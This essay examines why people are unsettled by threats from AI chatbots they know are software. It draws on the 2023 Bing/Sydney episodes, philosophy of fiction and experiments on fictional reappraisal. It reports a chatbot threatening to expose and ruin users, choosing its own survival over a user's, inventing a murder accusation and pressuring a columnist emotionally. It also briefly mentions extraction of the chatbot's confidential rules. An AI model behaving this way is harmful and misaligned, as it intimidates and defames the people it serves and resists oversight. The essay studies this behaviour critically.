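# Emotional effects of AI threats that people know are simulated

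## What it means to know that an AI threat is simulated

A simulated threat is a threatening message that its recipient believes has no real intention or capacity to harm behind it. Chatbots can generate such messages, along with insults, accusations and pleas for affection. Most people who use a chatbot know that it is software. Whether that knowledge protects them from fear, hurt or guilt is a psychological question, similar to the old puzzle of why people cry over characters in novels. Unlike a novel, a chatbot responds to the reader and can write about the reader's own life.

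The best-known early cases date from February 2023, and similar incidents with other chatbots have followed. Microsoft had just given a limited group of testers access to a new version of its Bing search engine with a built-in chatbot. The chatbot used a large language model from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. A large language model is a program that learns patterns from a vast body of text and composes replies by predicting which words should come next. Microsoft's code name for the chatbot was Sydney, and the name appeared repeatedly in the strange conversations that testers soon began to publish.

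### What Bing's testers read and what they felt

Marvin von Hagen, a 23-year-old student from Germany, got Microsoft's Bing chatbot to reveal what looked like its confidential operating rules and posted them on Twitter. Five days later, he asked it what it knew about him. TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That’s No Laughing Matter* reports that the chatbot correctly listed his publicly available details, described him as a potential threat to its "integrity and confidentiality", and ended with a smiley face. His tweet about the exchange, reproduced by My Modern Met, includes a harsher line, "My rules are more important than not harming you." Tangermann's *Microsoft’s Bing AI Now Threatening Users Who Provoke It* reports another reply, in which the chatbot compared the value of his survival with that of its own and concluded, "I would probably choose my own".

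NDTV (2023) covered a further exchange in which von Hagen claimed to have the hacking skills to shut the system down, then told the chatbot it was bluffing. In the version 91mobiles printed, the chatbot replied that it could make his personal details public, damage his reputation and spoil his prospects of finding work or earning a degree.

Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, recorded his screen as the chatbot made threats, including "I can blackmail you" and "I can ruin you", and then deleted them. He posted a second exchange, which he described as a threat to kill him. In the handout for *Ethics for Generative Agents*, a lecture he first gave that month, Lazar recalls that the chatbot also invited him to join a kidnapping conspiracy, and he calls it "vastly more engaging than vanilla ChatGPT". In the handout, he puts "threatening" in quotation marks and doesn't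 mention fear.

Matt O'Brien, a technology reporter at the Associated Press, received the longest list of abuse. His story, *Is Bing too belligerent?*, describes a conversation in which the chatbot's replies denied its past errors and threatened to expose him for spreading falsehoods. When he asked for an explanation, the text became more hostile. It compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin, claimed there was evidence tying him to a murder in the 1990s, and described him as too short, with an ugly face and bad teeth. According to NPR's *How Microsoft's experiment in artificial intelligence tech backfired* (Allyn, 2023), O'Brien knew that the chatbot could not think or feel, but he said that understanding how the system works "doesn't mean you don't become deeply unsettled" by its output.

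The most famous of these conversations was mainly a declaration of love, so it should not be counted as a threat. In *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, Roose (2023), a technology columnist at the New York Times, describes spending two hours with the chatbot on the evening of Valentine's Day. He asked about its "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the part of the psyche that a person hides and represses, and the chatbot produced a list of destructive fantasies. After about an hour, it produced a message declaring love for him. For much of the next hour, its replies returned to that theme, with repeated claims that he did not love his wife. Roose felt "thoroughly creeped out" and had trouble sleeping afterwards. He also knew that the model was predicting words, and he assured his readers that it could only talk about hacking and propaganda, not carry them out.

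None of the four men, in these accounts, reported fear that the chatbot would do what it had threatened, though people often retell the episode as one in which a machine terrified its users. Roose was "deeply unsettled, even frightened" by the technology's emergent abilities, and he worried that later systems would learn to push people into harmful acts. Von Hagen told TIME that he did not feel personally at risk, since the tool's capabilities were limited, but that he was "scared in the long term". O'Brien spoke of the unhinged things he had read.

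### Three things a person may know

To "know that it isn't real" can mean at least three different things, and a person may believe any one of them without the others:

- The speaker has no feelings or intentions. Nobody hates the reader and nobody is planning anything.
- The exchange is fiction or a test. Someone asked for the hostility, or scripted it, as part of a story, a game or an experiment.
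- The threatened harm cannot happen.

O'Brien was sure that the chatbot had no feelings, but he had no reason to take its abuse for fiction. He was trying out a search product, nobody had scripted the insults, and Microsoft described the style as unintended. Only part of Roose's conversation was framed as fiction. The fantasies about hacking came during a game of make-believe, in which he and the chatbot imagined something as real without claiming that it was. The chatbot's text labelled the passage an experiment and "not the real me". The declaration of love came, in his words, "out of nowhere", without any such label.

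For threats, the most important distinction is between knowing that an AI has no intentions and knowing that it can't cause harm. After the message about his job and degree, von Hagen could be completely certain that a language model bears no grudge and still not know whether his reputation was safe, because damage to a reputation does not require a grudge. The chatbot could search the web and had already assembled his public details. If an employer typed in his name and the chatbot returned those details with an invented crime attached, he would be harmed even though nobody had meant it. Such invention was a real possibility, as the supposed murder evidence against O'Brien showed. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, also complained in The Washington Post's *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you* that the chatbot sometimes defamed living people.

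To rule out the harm, the reader needs to know what the software can reach, what it stores, and who else will see its output. These facts change. Roose's assurance that the system could only talk applied to one product in one month. A year later, in *Frontier AI Ethics*, Lazar (2024) wrote about language model agents, in which a language model calls on other software and takes sequences of actions without supervision. By then, ChatGPT could browse the web and run code. If an agent with access to someone's mailbox produced the sentence about exposing personal information, that person would have a practical reason for concern, whatever they thought about machine minds. Lazar's handout makes the same point about Sydney, which he thought could pose real risks even if it was only a simulated agent.

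Someone could also believe that a chatbot is sentient and still be quite sure that it has no means of hurting anyone. Google fired the engineer Blake Lemoine after he claimed that its language model LaMDA was sentient, but a person can share that belief about a chatbot without thinking it dangerous. Von Hagen said he was calm because the tool's powers were limited, which leaves open what he thought about its intentions.

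Strictly speaking, a message is a simulated threat only to a reader who has ruled out both that the AI intends harm and that it could cause harm. A reader who has ruled out only the intention may be afraid because they have made a sensible estimate of the risk. An experimenter who tells participants only "you are talking to an AI" cannot know whether they have ruled out both or just the intention.

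People can hold each of these beliefs to different degrees. Psychologists use the term "perceived reality" for how far a person takes an event, a speaker or a danger to be real, and it can presumably shift within one evening. Roose wrote about what he knew "in the light of day", but his column is less clear on how firmly he believed it that night, two hours into the conversation.

### Which emotion

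Fear for oneself is about a future harm, so a person who is certain that the harm cannot happen has the best possible reason not to be afraid.

Unlike a threat, an insult is complete once it is read, so the chatbot's lack of power to act in the world made no difference when O'Brien read the remark about his teeth. The thought that nobody actually held that opinion of him was the only thing that might have made it hurt less. Hurt and anger also depend on self-relevance, which is how closely a message bears on a person's own life, memories, values or goals. The chatbot attacked O'Brien's reporting and Roose's marriage, and a generic insult would have had less effect.

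A reader may also feel distress for a third person whom the message threatens, or for the chatbot itself. The transcripts contain much that could prompt pity for the chatbot. The shadow-self passage includes a complaint about being stuck in a chatbox, and Roose's conversation ended with a plea to "be loved by you" and a crying emoji. This pity should fade if the reader is convinced that the chatbot isn't suffering, but that conviction would not ease distress over a threatened relative, which depends on whether the harm can happen.

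Guilt concerns the reader's own conduct. The chatbot accused von Hagen of violating its trust, and told another user, who had corrected it about what year it was, "You have been a bad user." To feel guilty, that user would have to think he had done something wrong, which is hard to reconcile with believing there was no one to wrong. None of the four reported guilt.

All of this describes a reader whose feelings follow his beliefs, and O'Brien's evidently did so only in part. It is also unclear what he felt. He and Roose both used the word "unsettled", which fits none of the categories neatly. It might mean unease at software that sounds like an angry person, or be a reporter's way of admitting to some hurt.

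### How researchers measure it

Self-report, which means asking people in an interview or on a rating scale what they feel, is the most direct way to identify an emotion. It misses feelings that people don't notice or would rather not admit, and memory can alter the rest. Admitting an emotional reaction to a machine can be especially embarrassing. Before describing his own, Roose said that he prides himself on being rational and had rolled his eyes at Lemoine. Someone with that self-image has a motive to understate a reaction, though a columnist also has a motive to exaggerate one that makes a good story.

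Bodily signals do not depend on what people are willing to report. The most common measure in this field is skin conductance, which tracks sweating. Two electrodes on the hand pass a tiny current through the skin, which conducts it better when the sweat glands become more active, usually within a few seconds of something arousing. Skin conductance measures bodily arousal, but not whether the feeling is pleasant. Roose, for example, called his conversation "bewildering and enthralling" as well as disturbing, and a skin conductance reading could not have shown whether he was enthralled or disturbed.

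The late positive potential is a brain signal that researchers record with electrodes on the scalp. It appears roughly half a second after a person sees a picture or a word, and it usually grows with sustained attention to emotional material. Both pleasant and unpleasant pictures raise it, so it cannot be used to identify fear. The signal is small compared with the brain's background activity, so researchers have to average it over many presentations. This makes it much better suited to a series of pictures than to a single long conversation.

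Behaviour is what people do, such as closing the window, giving in to a demand, or avoiding the program afterwards. It is the most important measure for anyone worried about practical harm, but it is a poor guide to feeling. Roose felt creeped out but stayed to see whether the chatbot would go back to being a search tool, and asked it for help buying a rake. Von Hagen responded to a threat by calling it a bluff. An observer who recorded only whether they left the conversation would have counted both men as untroubled.

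### How far the Bing accounts go

The evidence from Bing concerns a real chatbot, and the evidence on emotion consists of self-reports made after the event by a few people, most of whom write about technology for a living. One honest case is enough to show that a well-informed adult can know that a chatbot neither thinks nor feels and still find its abuse deeply unsettling, and there is no particular reason to doubt O'Brien.

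The accounts cannot show how common such reactions are, because testers who were not upset by a threat had little reason to publish anything. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, told Allyn that the bad conversations were "literally a handful of examples" when the preview had reached a million testers. He was defending his product and counting odd outputs the company had noticed. Nobody had asked the million testers how they felt. Microsoft also blamed sessions of 15 or more questions and told The Washington Post that 90 percent of conversations were shorter than that, but O'Brien had received defensive replies after only a handful of questions. Narayanan thought that the chatbot "often" left users deeply disturbed but gave no figure.

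Reporters also filled in feelings that nobody had described. In *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, Mollman (2023) reported on a complaint about an earlier version of Sydney that Deepa Gupta, a user in India, had posted on a Microsoft forum in November 2022. According to the article, Gupta ended up as unsettled as Roose, but it quotes only a remark that the chatbot "became rude" and lines attributed to the chatbot. Fortune, which published the article, could not confirm that those lines were authentic.

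The accounts also do not show what caused the reactions. Even the origin of the replies is uncertain. Roose suspected science fiction in the training text or his own leading questions, and Microsoft's chief technology officer said he did not know. The feelings, too, have several possible causes. O'Brien may have reacted to the insults themselves, or to the shock of getting them from a search engine that had impressed him minutes earlier. Roose talked with the chatbot for two hours late in the evening and came away with a foreboding about where AI was heading, which might have kept him awake even if the conversation had been polite. To separate these causes, a researcher would have to send the same words to comparable groups of people and vary only what each group believed about the sender and the danger. Bing's testers did not provide this comparison, and it soon became harder to make on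 the live product. Within days Microsoft had capped conversations at five questions per session, and the chatbot began politely refusing to continue when asked about its feelings.

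## Why disbelief does not switch emotion off

O'Brien knew that the Bing chatbot could not think or feel, but its abuse still unsettled him. Since the 1970s, philosophers have argued about similar cases, such as a person who cries over a character in a novel or grips the armrest during a horror film. Their work is about fiction, mostly fear and pity, and almost all of it relies on examples that readers can compare with their own experience rather than on experiments. It is still useful here because the philosophers disagree about how disbelief affects emotion, and their answers lead to different expectations about how people will react to chatbots.

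### Three claims that cannot all be true

Philosophers call the puzzle the paradox of fiction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Paradox of Fiction* sets it out as three claims, each of which looks true:

- A story can move people only if they believe that its characters and events are real.
- People who knowingly read a novel or watch a fictional film do not believe this.
- Novels and films do move people.

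They contradict one another, so anyone who wants to solve the puzzle has to give one of them up or weaken it.

The British philosopher Colin Radford began the modern debate with an article in 1975. He defended the link between emotion and belief with the example of someone who hears a heart-wrenching story and later learns that it was a lie. Their grief ends, and they may feel embarrassed instead at having believed the story.

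Radford gave two reasons to reject the idea that viewers stop disbelieving because a good film makes them forget for a while that they are watching one. People at horror films and tragedies often enjoy their own fear or sadness, which they would not do if they had really forgotten. Viewers who had forgotten would also try to help when a character came under attack, or at least think that they should.

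He therefore concluded that tears for fictional characters are "irrational, incoherent, and inconsistent". To reach this conclusion, he had to weaken the link between emotion and belief, allowing that people can grieve without believing the loss is real, but not rationally. In 1977 he described the response to a film monster as a brute reaction that overrides what viewers know, and he thought this clash made them laugh at the film and at themselves.

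Critics usually complain that Radford accepted the mystery instead of solving it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nearly everyone who writes on the subject credits him with starting the debate, but none of them has adopted his view. Calling an emotion irrational evaluates it but doesn't explain why one film produces it and another doesn't. In Radford's defence, people certainly do have emotions that conflict with their beliefs. Some people who accept that flying is safe, for example, are terrified on every flight. But they would usually like to be rid of their fear, whereas filmgoers pay to be frightened, and it would be odd if a whole art form depended on its audience being confused.

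### Charles and the green slime

The American philosopher Kendall Walton based his answer on the example of Charles, a man watching a horror film in which green slime oozes towards the camera. Charles tenses, clutches his chair, shrieks, and later says he was terrified. Walton thought Charles had not been afraid of the slime. He therefore rejected the claim that fiction produces the ordinary emotions people report.

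Walton's model was a children's game in which a father pretends to be a monster and lunges at his child, who runs away screaming and comes straight back for more. Walton called the father a prop, an object that determines what the players are to imagine. The film is also a prop, and with it Charles is to imagine a slime coming at him. He knows that this is happening in the game, and that knowledge causes a real pounding pulse and real sweat. Walton called the resulting state "quasi-fear" and held that it is true only within the game that Charles is afraid.

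In 1978 Walton thought it common sense that fear involves believing oneself to be in danger. *How Emotions About Fictional Objects Motivate Behavior* (Scarantino, 2026) explains that he later stopped relying on this claim. In his 1990 book, Walton discussed Frances, whom a rabid dog had attacked in childhood. She fears every dog, even gentle old Fido, but she lets her children play with Fido, so she evidently doesn't believe he is dangerous. Walton relied instead on what fear makes people do. Frances runs when Fido approaches, but Charles, Walton's example of someone watching a horror film, has no inclination to leave the cinema or call the police. Walton argued that a state without any such inclination cannot be fear.

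Philosophers have for decades resisted the idea that emotional responses to fiction are part of a game of make-believe. *Quasi-Emotions Revisited* (Van Leeuwen, 2024) mentions a graduate student who presented the idea at a conference and found the audience "quite unsympathetic". Noël Carroll, a philosopher of film, objected that people can choose whether to play a game, but *The Exorcist* overwhelmed him and he did not think he could have chosen to stay unmoved. He also argued that playing along could not make a film like *The Brain from Planet Arous* frightening. Glenn Hartz described a tear-jerker that his teenage daughter had talked him into seeing. He thought it had no artistry and couldn't wait for it to end, but he still cried at the climax.

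Alex Neill pointed out that these complaints partly misread Walton, who never said that Charles was faking. The sensations are real, and the dispute is over what they are sensations of. This is a fair defence, but it makes the dispute depend on whether fear has to motivate action, and Scarantino finds a contradiction in Walton's position on this. Walton allowed that quasi-emotions are a kind of emotion. If so, some emotions do not motivate anyone, and Charles's fear of the slime could be one of them.

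Scarantino thinks that Charles does have a motive to escape. He defines being motivated as having a goal, preparing for it mentally and physically, and pursuing it if circumstances allow. Charles's tense muscles fit the preparation, but he does not try to escape because he knows he is watching a film. On this view, disbelief affects what a person does with an emotion but does not remove it. This is less reassuring about chatbots than Walton's view, because people sometimes fail to restrain themselves.

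### Imagining a danger without believing in it

Peter Lamarque and Carroll rejected the idea that emotion requires belief. According to their thought theory, which Lamarque first set out in 1981, the thought of a danger can be enough to frighten someone. A person standing well back from a cliff edge can shiver at the thought of falling without believing that she will.

Walton considered this a dodge. In a passage quoted in a student's blog post, *Imagination and Experiencing Fiction* (2008), he complained that its defenders start by assuming that Charles is afraid, notice that Charles does not think he is in danger, and then invent "a weaker requirement" to protect the assumption. The best reply is an example from outside fiction that Walton himself supplied. Frances fears Fido without believing him dangerous, and her case supports the weaker requirement without assuming that Charles is afraid.

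It is harder to say what Charles is afraid of. Lamarque's answer was "the imagined slime", but he denied that Charles literally fears the slime. *Responding to Fiction with Emotion and Imagination* calls this denial puzzling, since fearing an imagined slime seems to be just what fearing a slime in a film is.

Most thoughts of danger also have no emotional effect. Someone can read the words "a slime is coming to kill you" without feeling afraid. Defenders of the theory can answer that the thought has to be vivid and hold the person's attention. That seems right, but then vividness explains much of the fear, and the theory needs a way to identify vivid thoughts other than by the fear they produce.

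Tamar Gendler, a philosopher at Yale, described a faster and cruder process. In 2008 she introduced the word "alief" for an automatic response that combines a perception, a feeling and an impulse to act. One of her examples is the glass walkway over the Grand Canyon. Visitors who step onto it believe it will hold them, but the sight of the drop still makes them tremble. Like the thought theory, this account does not require people to believe they are in danger, and it explains why telling oneself that the glass is strong helps so little. Critics object that the three components are already familiar, and that naming the combination does not make it a single mental state. Gendler answers that the three are activated together, and that explanations in terms of belief, desire and imagination leave this out.

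Hartz had a similar idea but kept the word "belief". He proposed that certain sights automatically produce beliefs that viewers are not conscious of and would disown if asked. On this view, Charles in a way believes the slime is real. But it is hard to say what makes something a belief if the person denies it and doesn't act on it.

### How an appraisal differs from a belief

The Dutch psychologist Nico Frijda included a "law of apparent reality" in *The laws of emotion* (1988). According to this law, an emotion arises when a person appraises an event as real, and the emotion is stronger the more real the event seems. Radford's condition for emotion also involves reality, but he was talking about beliefs rather than appraisals.

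The psychologist Richard Lazarus held that every emotion depends on an appraisal, which is an assessment of what a situation means for the things a person cares about, such as her safety, family or reputation. An appraisal can be quick and unconscious. In *Cognition and Motivation in Emotion* (1991), he argued that knowledge is necessary for an emotion but not sufficient. Someone may know for years that employers can read public posts, yet feel nothing until she realizes that her own employer will read what she posted last night.

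People can also appraise something as dangerous without believing that it is. A considered belief is a conclusion from evidence that guides what a person says and plans. Frances lets her children play with the dog Fido because she believes he is harmless, but runs from him because she appraises him as dangerous. According to Scarantino, emotion theorists now commonly accept that an appraisal is enough for an emotion, even without a matching belief. It seems to follow, he adds, that Charles, watching the slime on the screen, is afraid in the ordinary sense of the word. Disbelief would then calm Charles only to the extent that it changed his appraisal, and reminding him that the slime is a special effect would not change what he sees.

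Frijda's law risks being circular. If the film frightens Charles, a defender can always say that he appraised the slime as real, and if it bores him, that he did not. To test the law, researchers have to measure or manipulate perceived reality separately from the emotion. They could then also compare the law with the thought theory, using cases where someone pictures a danger in detail but finds it completely unreal. Lamarque and Carroll would expect that person to be afraid, while Frijda would expect her to be calm.

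### From the slime to a chatbot

Suppose Charles now asks a chatbot app for a horror story about a blackmailer. In earlier conversations he mentioned his name, his wife, and a loan he has not told her about. He has made sure that the app cannot send messages or reach his accounts, so this is a simulated threat in the strict sense. The blackmailer addresses him by name, mentions the loan, and threatens to tell his wife. When Charles types that it's only a program, the blackmailer mocks him for needing to say so.

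In the film, by contrast, the slime moved towards the camera, and so towards everyone in the cinema, and Charles could do nothing to change its course.

The paradox arose because audiences do not believe in the things that move them. In this version, the blackmailer is fictional, but the wife and the loan are real, and Charles believes in both. If the message makes him ashamed of the loan, his shame is no more paradoxical than if a friend's remark had caused it. Some philosophers explain emotional responses to fiction in general this way. On their "counterpart theory", a story causes emotions about real people and situations that it brings to mind. Walton accepted that this happens. He thought that a child who knew the slime was unreal might still worry that real slimes exist, and have nightmares about them. Charles could be ashamed of the loan and afraid of the blackmailer at the same time,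 and an experimenter who asked only how upset he was would get a single rating that combined both.

The theories differ about Charles's fear of the blackmailer. Radford would call it irrational, since Charles has ruled out the danger, and would expect him to laugh at himself. Radford described no mechanism, so we can't tell from his view whether hearing one's own name makes the fear stronger.

Walton would expect quasi-fear, and perhaps a richer kind, because Charles can now speak in the game. Pleading with the blackmailer would be part of that game. It would be harder to explain why Charles might confess to his wife before the blackmailer could tell her, unless he secretly doubted that the app was harmless. If Walton is right, people who are not playing the game should feel very little.

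For Lamarque and Carroll, Charles only needs to have the threat vividly in mind; he doesn't have to play make-believe. His own life provides details that a screenwriter would have to invent, so they should expect a stronger reaction than the film produced, and a weaker one if he is half watching television. On Gendler's account, the cues should matter most. A message that opens with his name and arrives seconds after he has typed something resembles a message from a person, and he may flinch before he can reflect. If so, repeated exposure should dull the response better than argument would.

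According to Frijda's law, the name, the accurate detail and the fitting reply can all make the threat seem more real without changing Charles's considered belief. The effect should also be fragile, so much of the menace should disappear if the blackmailer gets the wife's name wrong.

So a finding that personal threats upset people more than generic ones would fit at least three of these views and could not show which of them is right.

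Charles can also act on the chatbot, which he could not do with the slime. Derek Matravers has argued that emotions motivate people only when they confront a situation, not when they meet it through a representation such as a novel or a news report. A threat in a chat window represents a blackmailer, but Charles also confronts it, since he can answer it, insult it or close it. If Scarantino is right that Charles had a motive to act in the cinema too, the chatbot differs in that he can act on it.

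### Readers who play along

Several philosophers have applied Walton's theory to chatbots. In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) asks how people can understand a chatbot's output. On most theories of meaning, words mean something because a speaker intends to communicate or follows a social convention. A chatbot does neither, so its output should be meaningless. Mallory prefers to say that people use the text as a prop, rather than that they are all deluded. He borrows Walton's example of natural cracks in a rock that happen to spell out the beginning of a story about three bears. People who know that nobody wrote the story can still read it, laugh and cry.

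Mallory's view implies that when a language model writes "I can ruin you", nobody has threatened the reader, but the reader can still read the words as a threat without being confused about what a language model is. Mallory doesn't deny that some people are deluded, and cites the controversy over LaMDA, but he argues that delusion is neither necessary nor the norm.

His account also allows that the reader can learn from the make-believe. Walton noted that people describe Italy as a boot to explain where a town is. Listeners imagine a boot but learn real geography. People use chatbots in much the same way when they ask for the capital of Burkina Faso. This separates chatbots from ordinary fiction as cognitive scientists tend to define it. In *Taking the unreal seriously*, Gander, Szita and colleagues (2023) describe fictional information as "decoupled" from the real world, meaning that nobody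 is meant to check it against the facts, and say it often doesn't refer to the self. A chatbot's message can lack both features. A reader who takes "I know where you work" as a line from a make-believe villain may still notice that the address underneath is correct.

Voinea, Register and colleagues (2026), in *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users*, extend the make-believe account to companion chatbots. They note that Joel Krueger and Tom Roberts defended a similar position in 2024. Both hold that users can become emotionally invested in a companion while knowing that it has no consciousness, empathy or regard for them. Voinea and colleagues add that a chatbot's text is a "responsive" prop, unlike the fixed text of an older prop such as a novel. The user tells the chatbot what to be and then responds to what it produces, so both contribute to the fiction, and the user can bring real life into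 it at any point.

One example is Ayrin, a 28-year-old woman who customised ChatGPT to act as a boyfriend named Leo. She told it about her life and her sexual fantasies, and its replies included invented details, such as two other lovers for Leo. "I don't actually believe he's real," she said, "but the effects that he has on my life are real." Another woman compared her relationship with a chatbot to reading romance novels, which people enjoy even though they know the stories aren't true.

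Voinea and colleagues also describe chatbots as "leaky" fiction. A book has chapters and a last page, but a companion chatbot is available at any hour, remembers earlier conversations, and appears in a window that looks like a text chat with a friend. Voinea and colleagues think most users can still keep the fiction separate from the rest of their lives, though the design makes this harder.

These testimonies show that some people can describe a chatbot accurately and still feel strongly about it. They come from a handful of users who had sought out comfort or romance, and none of them was describing a threat. The move from willing partners to unwilling targets is also where I think the account—

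which fits Ayrin well—runs into trouble. Walton's minimal condition for taking part in a game of make-believe is that people consider themselves subject to its rules. Ayrin did. O'Brien was testing a search engine, and nobody had proposed a game. A defender could reply that he joined one tacitly as soon as he read the output as speech. Carroll had already found it hard to believe that cinema audiences play a game without any awareness of it, and it is no easier to believe about a reporter checking a product. For unsought abuse, appraisal or alief seems the better explanation, because neither requires the reader to play.

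The make-believe account does not imply that the user is safe. In *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI*, Friend and Goffin (2025) grant that the account offers insights but argue that it does not resolve the ethical concerns about chatbots, such as emotional dependency and exploitation.

According to Neuroscience News' *AI Make-Believe Allows Deep Emotional Bonds Without Moral Guilt*, Roberts argues that people have few qualms about wiping a chatbot's memory or switching it off because they know that, morally, little is at stake. If he is right, a chatbot's pleas might produce affection or pity without any sense of having wronged someone. His argument is philosophical, though, and how guilty users feel would still need to be measured.

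### Threats from a role-playing machine

The software can also be said to play a part. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) proposed role-play as a way to describe chatbots without attributing human minds to them. Developers place a hidden passage before each conversation, typically a description of a helpful assistant with some sample dialogue, and the model generates a likely continuation. As the conversation grows, the user's messages and the model's own replies add to that description or override it. If the exchange starts to resemble a scene with a rejected lover, or with a computer that attacks humans to protect itself, the model can draw on the many novels and screenplays in its training text to continue it. On this reading, the Bing chatbot's line about choosing its own survival over von Hagen's did not express a wish to survive.

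Shanahan and colleagues compare how a person and a chatbot play 20 questions. A person answering the questions picks an object and sticks to it. A chatbot generates each answer to fit the previous ones, and if the user regenerates the final answer, it will sometimes name a different object. A chatbot's threat to reveal a secret tomorrow may likewise have no plan behind it, and a regenerated reply might contain an apology.

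They nevertheless warn that a chatbot role-playing an instinct for survival could do at least as much harm as a real person facing a severe threat. If it can use email, post on social media or access a bank account, what it does in character has real consequences. A user tricked into sending money has still lost it, even if the chatbot was only playing a role.

The argument is sound for software with that kind of access, but that software's threats are not simulated. The argument doesn't show that a threat can hurt someone who has correctly ruled out such access. The user in the money example has been deceived. When Shanahan and colleagues discuss emotional harm, they also have in mind a "naive or vulnerable" user who comes to see human feelings in the software. Charles knows what the app is and what it can access, so any harm to him has to come through his own feelings or actions.

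A chatbot also differs from a desperate person who makes a threat in earnest. The person will remember the threat the next day and work towards carrying it out, while a chatbot without a record of the conversation may never return to it. This difference offers little protection, because software that keeps notes could preserve a threat. Shanahan and colleagues mention in a footnote that a chatbot playing 20 questions could similarly fix its object by writing it down in a hidden monologue.

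They limited their analysis to base models, which have not had the further training that companies use to make chatbots polite, and said it was unclear how well the role-play description applies after that training. This uncertainty affects what one can say about the character behind a threat, but an email that the software sends in character still arrives.

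## How much a fiction label weakens emotion

Philosophers of fiction argued about why people respond to things they know are unreal, while psychologists have tried to measure how much weaker the response is. They usually show people the same picture or film clip labelled either "real" or "fiction" and compare the reactions. They call it fictional reappraisal when people regulate an emotion by taking its cause to be more or less real. Frijda's law predicts that the fiction label will weaken the emotion, and in most of these experiments it does so slightly.

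The experiments in this section used pictures of injured strangers, short films, faces and a rude interviewer. None involved a chatbot or a threat to the participants.

### Realistic pictures with random labels

Makowski, Sperduti and colleagues (2019), in *Phenomenal, bodily and brain correlates of fictional reappraisal*, showed 96 pictures to 33 young adults. Half were neutral scenes with people, and half were unpleasant scenes, including mutilations, war, car crashes and surgery. The experimenters claimed to be working with the European Film Academy, whose logo appeared on the first screen. They told participants that some pictures came from documentaries and amateur photographers, and the rest from film sets with actors, make-up and computer-generated effects. All the pictures actually came from a standard research collection, and a computer randomly labelled them as real or fictional.

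Each trial began with the word REAL or SIMULATION, followed by the picture for three seconds. Electrodes recorded skin conductance, heart rate and brain activity. Participants then rated how intense and how pleasant or unpleasant their emotion was, and how much the picture's subject mattered to them. They also said whether the picture reminded them of something they had lived through and whether they believed the label. The experimenters had warned them that a few labels would be wrong, so that one implausible label would not make them distrust the rest.

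The results are in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely the scores vary. Psychologists conventionally call a difference of 0.2 small and one of 0.8 large. When participants thought an unpleasant picture was simulated, their emotion was 0.25 standard deviations less intense and 0.15 less unpleasant. The simulation label lowered skin conductance by about 0.09 and the late positive potential by 0.10. The content of the pictures had a much larger effect. Among pictures that participants thought were real, unpleasant ones produced emotion 1.05 standard deviations more intense than neutral ones.

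### The share of emotion that remains

The drop is easier to interpret as a proportion of the original emotion. The share retained can be defined as:

**share retained = (threatening − neutral, under the fiction label) ÷ (threatening − neutral, under the real label)**

A share of 100 percent means the label made no difference to the extra emotion that threatening material produces. A share of zero means threatening material produced no more emotion than neutral material once people thought it was fiction. The formula subtracts the neutral response because a label can change reactions to any material, including pictures of people doing nothing in particular.

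Makowski and colleagues do not calculate this share, but it can be calculated from their figures, using unpleasant pictures as a proxy for threatening ones. The differences below are in standard deviations, except for heart rate, which is in beats per minute.

| Measure | Unpleasant vs neutral, "real" | Unpleasant vs neutral, "simulation" | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported intensity | 1.05 | 0.94 | 90% |
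| Reported unpleasantness | 1.61 | 1.39 | 86% |
| Skin conductance | 0.23 | 0.20 | 87% |
| Late positive potential | 0.19 | 0.035 | 18% |
| Slowing of the heart | 0.68 | 1.21 | 178% |

By their own account, participants kept nearly nine tenths of the emotion. That figure is high partly because they also found the neutral pictures less intense when they took them to be simulated. Comparing both sets of unpleasant pictures with neutral pictures that people took to be real gives a share of 76 percent for intensity. The first figure is suited to testing whether a label affects unpleasant material in particular, while the second is better for estimating how much calmer a label will make someone.

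The brain signal results seem to differ, but the 18 percent figure is unreliable. The late positive potential for neutral pictures rose slightly under the simulation label, which narrowed the gap between neutral and unpleasant pictures. Makowski and colleagues suspect that neutral pictures labelled REAL were duller than participants expected, and that a second brain signal overlapped with the one they were measuring. If the neutral pictures labelled REAL are used as the only baseline, the share is 47 percent. The estimate of 0.035 is also very uncertain, with a plausible range from slightly below zero to 0.12. It is reasonable to conclude that the label reduced sustained attention to the unpleasant pictures, but not that it removed four fifths of the emotion.

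The heart slows briefly when people pay close attention, so the greater slowing does not mean that participants felt nearly twice as much emotion. Deciding whether a realistic wound was make-up may have taken more attention than accepting that it was real.

Other experiments support some of these results. Makowski and colleagues cite work by Mocaiber's group that also found a smaller late positive potential for pictures presented as fictional. The skin conductance result is less secure, because two earlier studies by members of the Paris team found no reliable difference, though both showed a trend in the same direction. The 2019 study had more participants, more pictures and better signal processing, which might explain why it detected such a small effect.

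### Labels that people did not believe

Participants often didn't believe the labels, which limits any effect that depends on belief. They accepted 87 percent of the REAL labels on neutral pictures, but only about 57 percent of the SIMULATION labels on unpleasant ones. They also rejected about 30 percent of the REAL labels on unpleasant pictures. Makowski and colleagues suggest that some people may have protected themselves by deciding, unprompted, that a horrible picture was staged.

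This doubt can hide a strong effect. In an invented example, an unpleasant picture produces 100 units of emotion in someone who thinks it is real and 60 in someone who thinks it is staged, while neutral pictures produce none. The true share retained is 60 percent. But if the simulation label is believed only 57 percent of the time, the average response under it is about 77 units. If the real label is disbelieved 30 percent of the time, the average under it is 88. Comparing responses by label would then give a share of 88 percent, almost exactly the share found in the skin conductance data.

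For reported intensity and unpleasantness, Makowski and colleagues sorted the pictures by what each participant believed, because this predicted the ratings better than the label did. Sorting by belief avoids the dilution, but beliefs were not randomly assigned as the labels were. A participant who feels little when viewing a picture may conclude that it is fake. The 90 percent for intensity could therefore exaggerate the effect of disbelief, while the 87 percent for skin conductance probably understates it.

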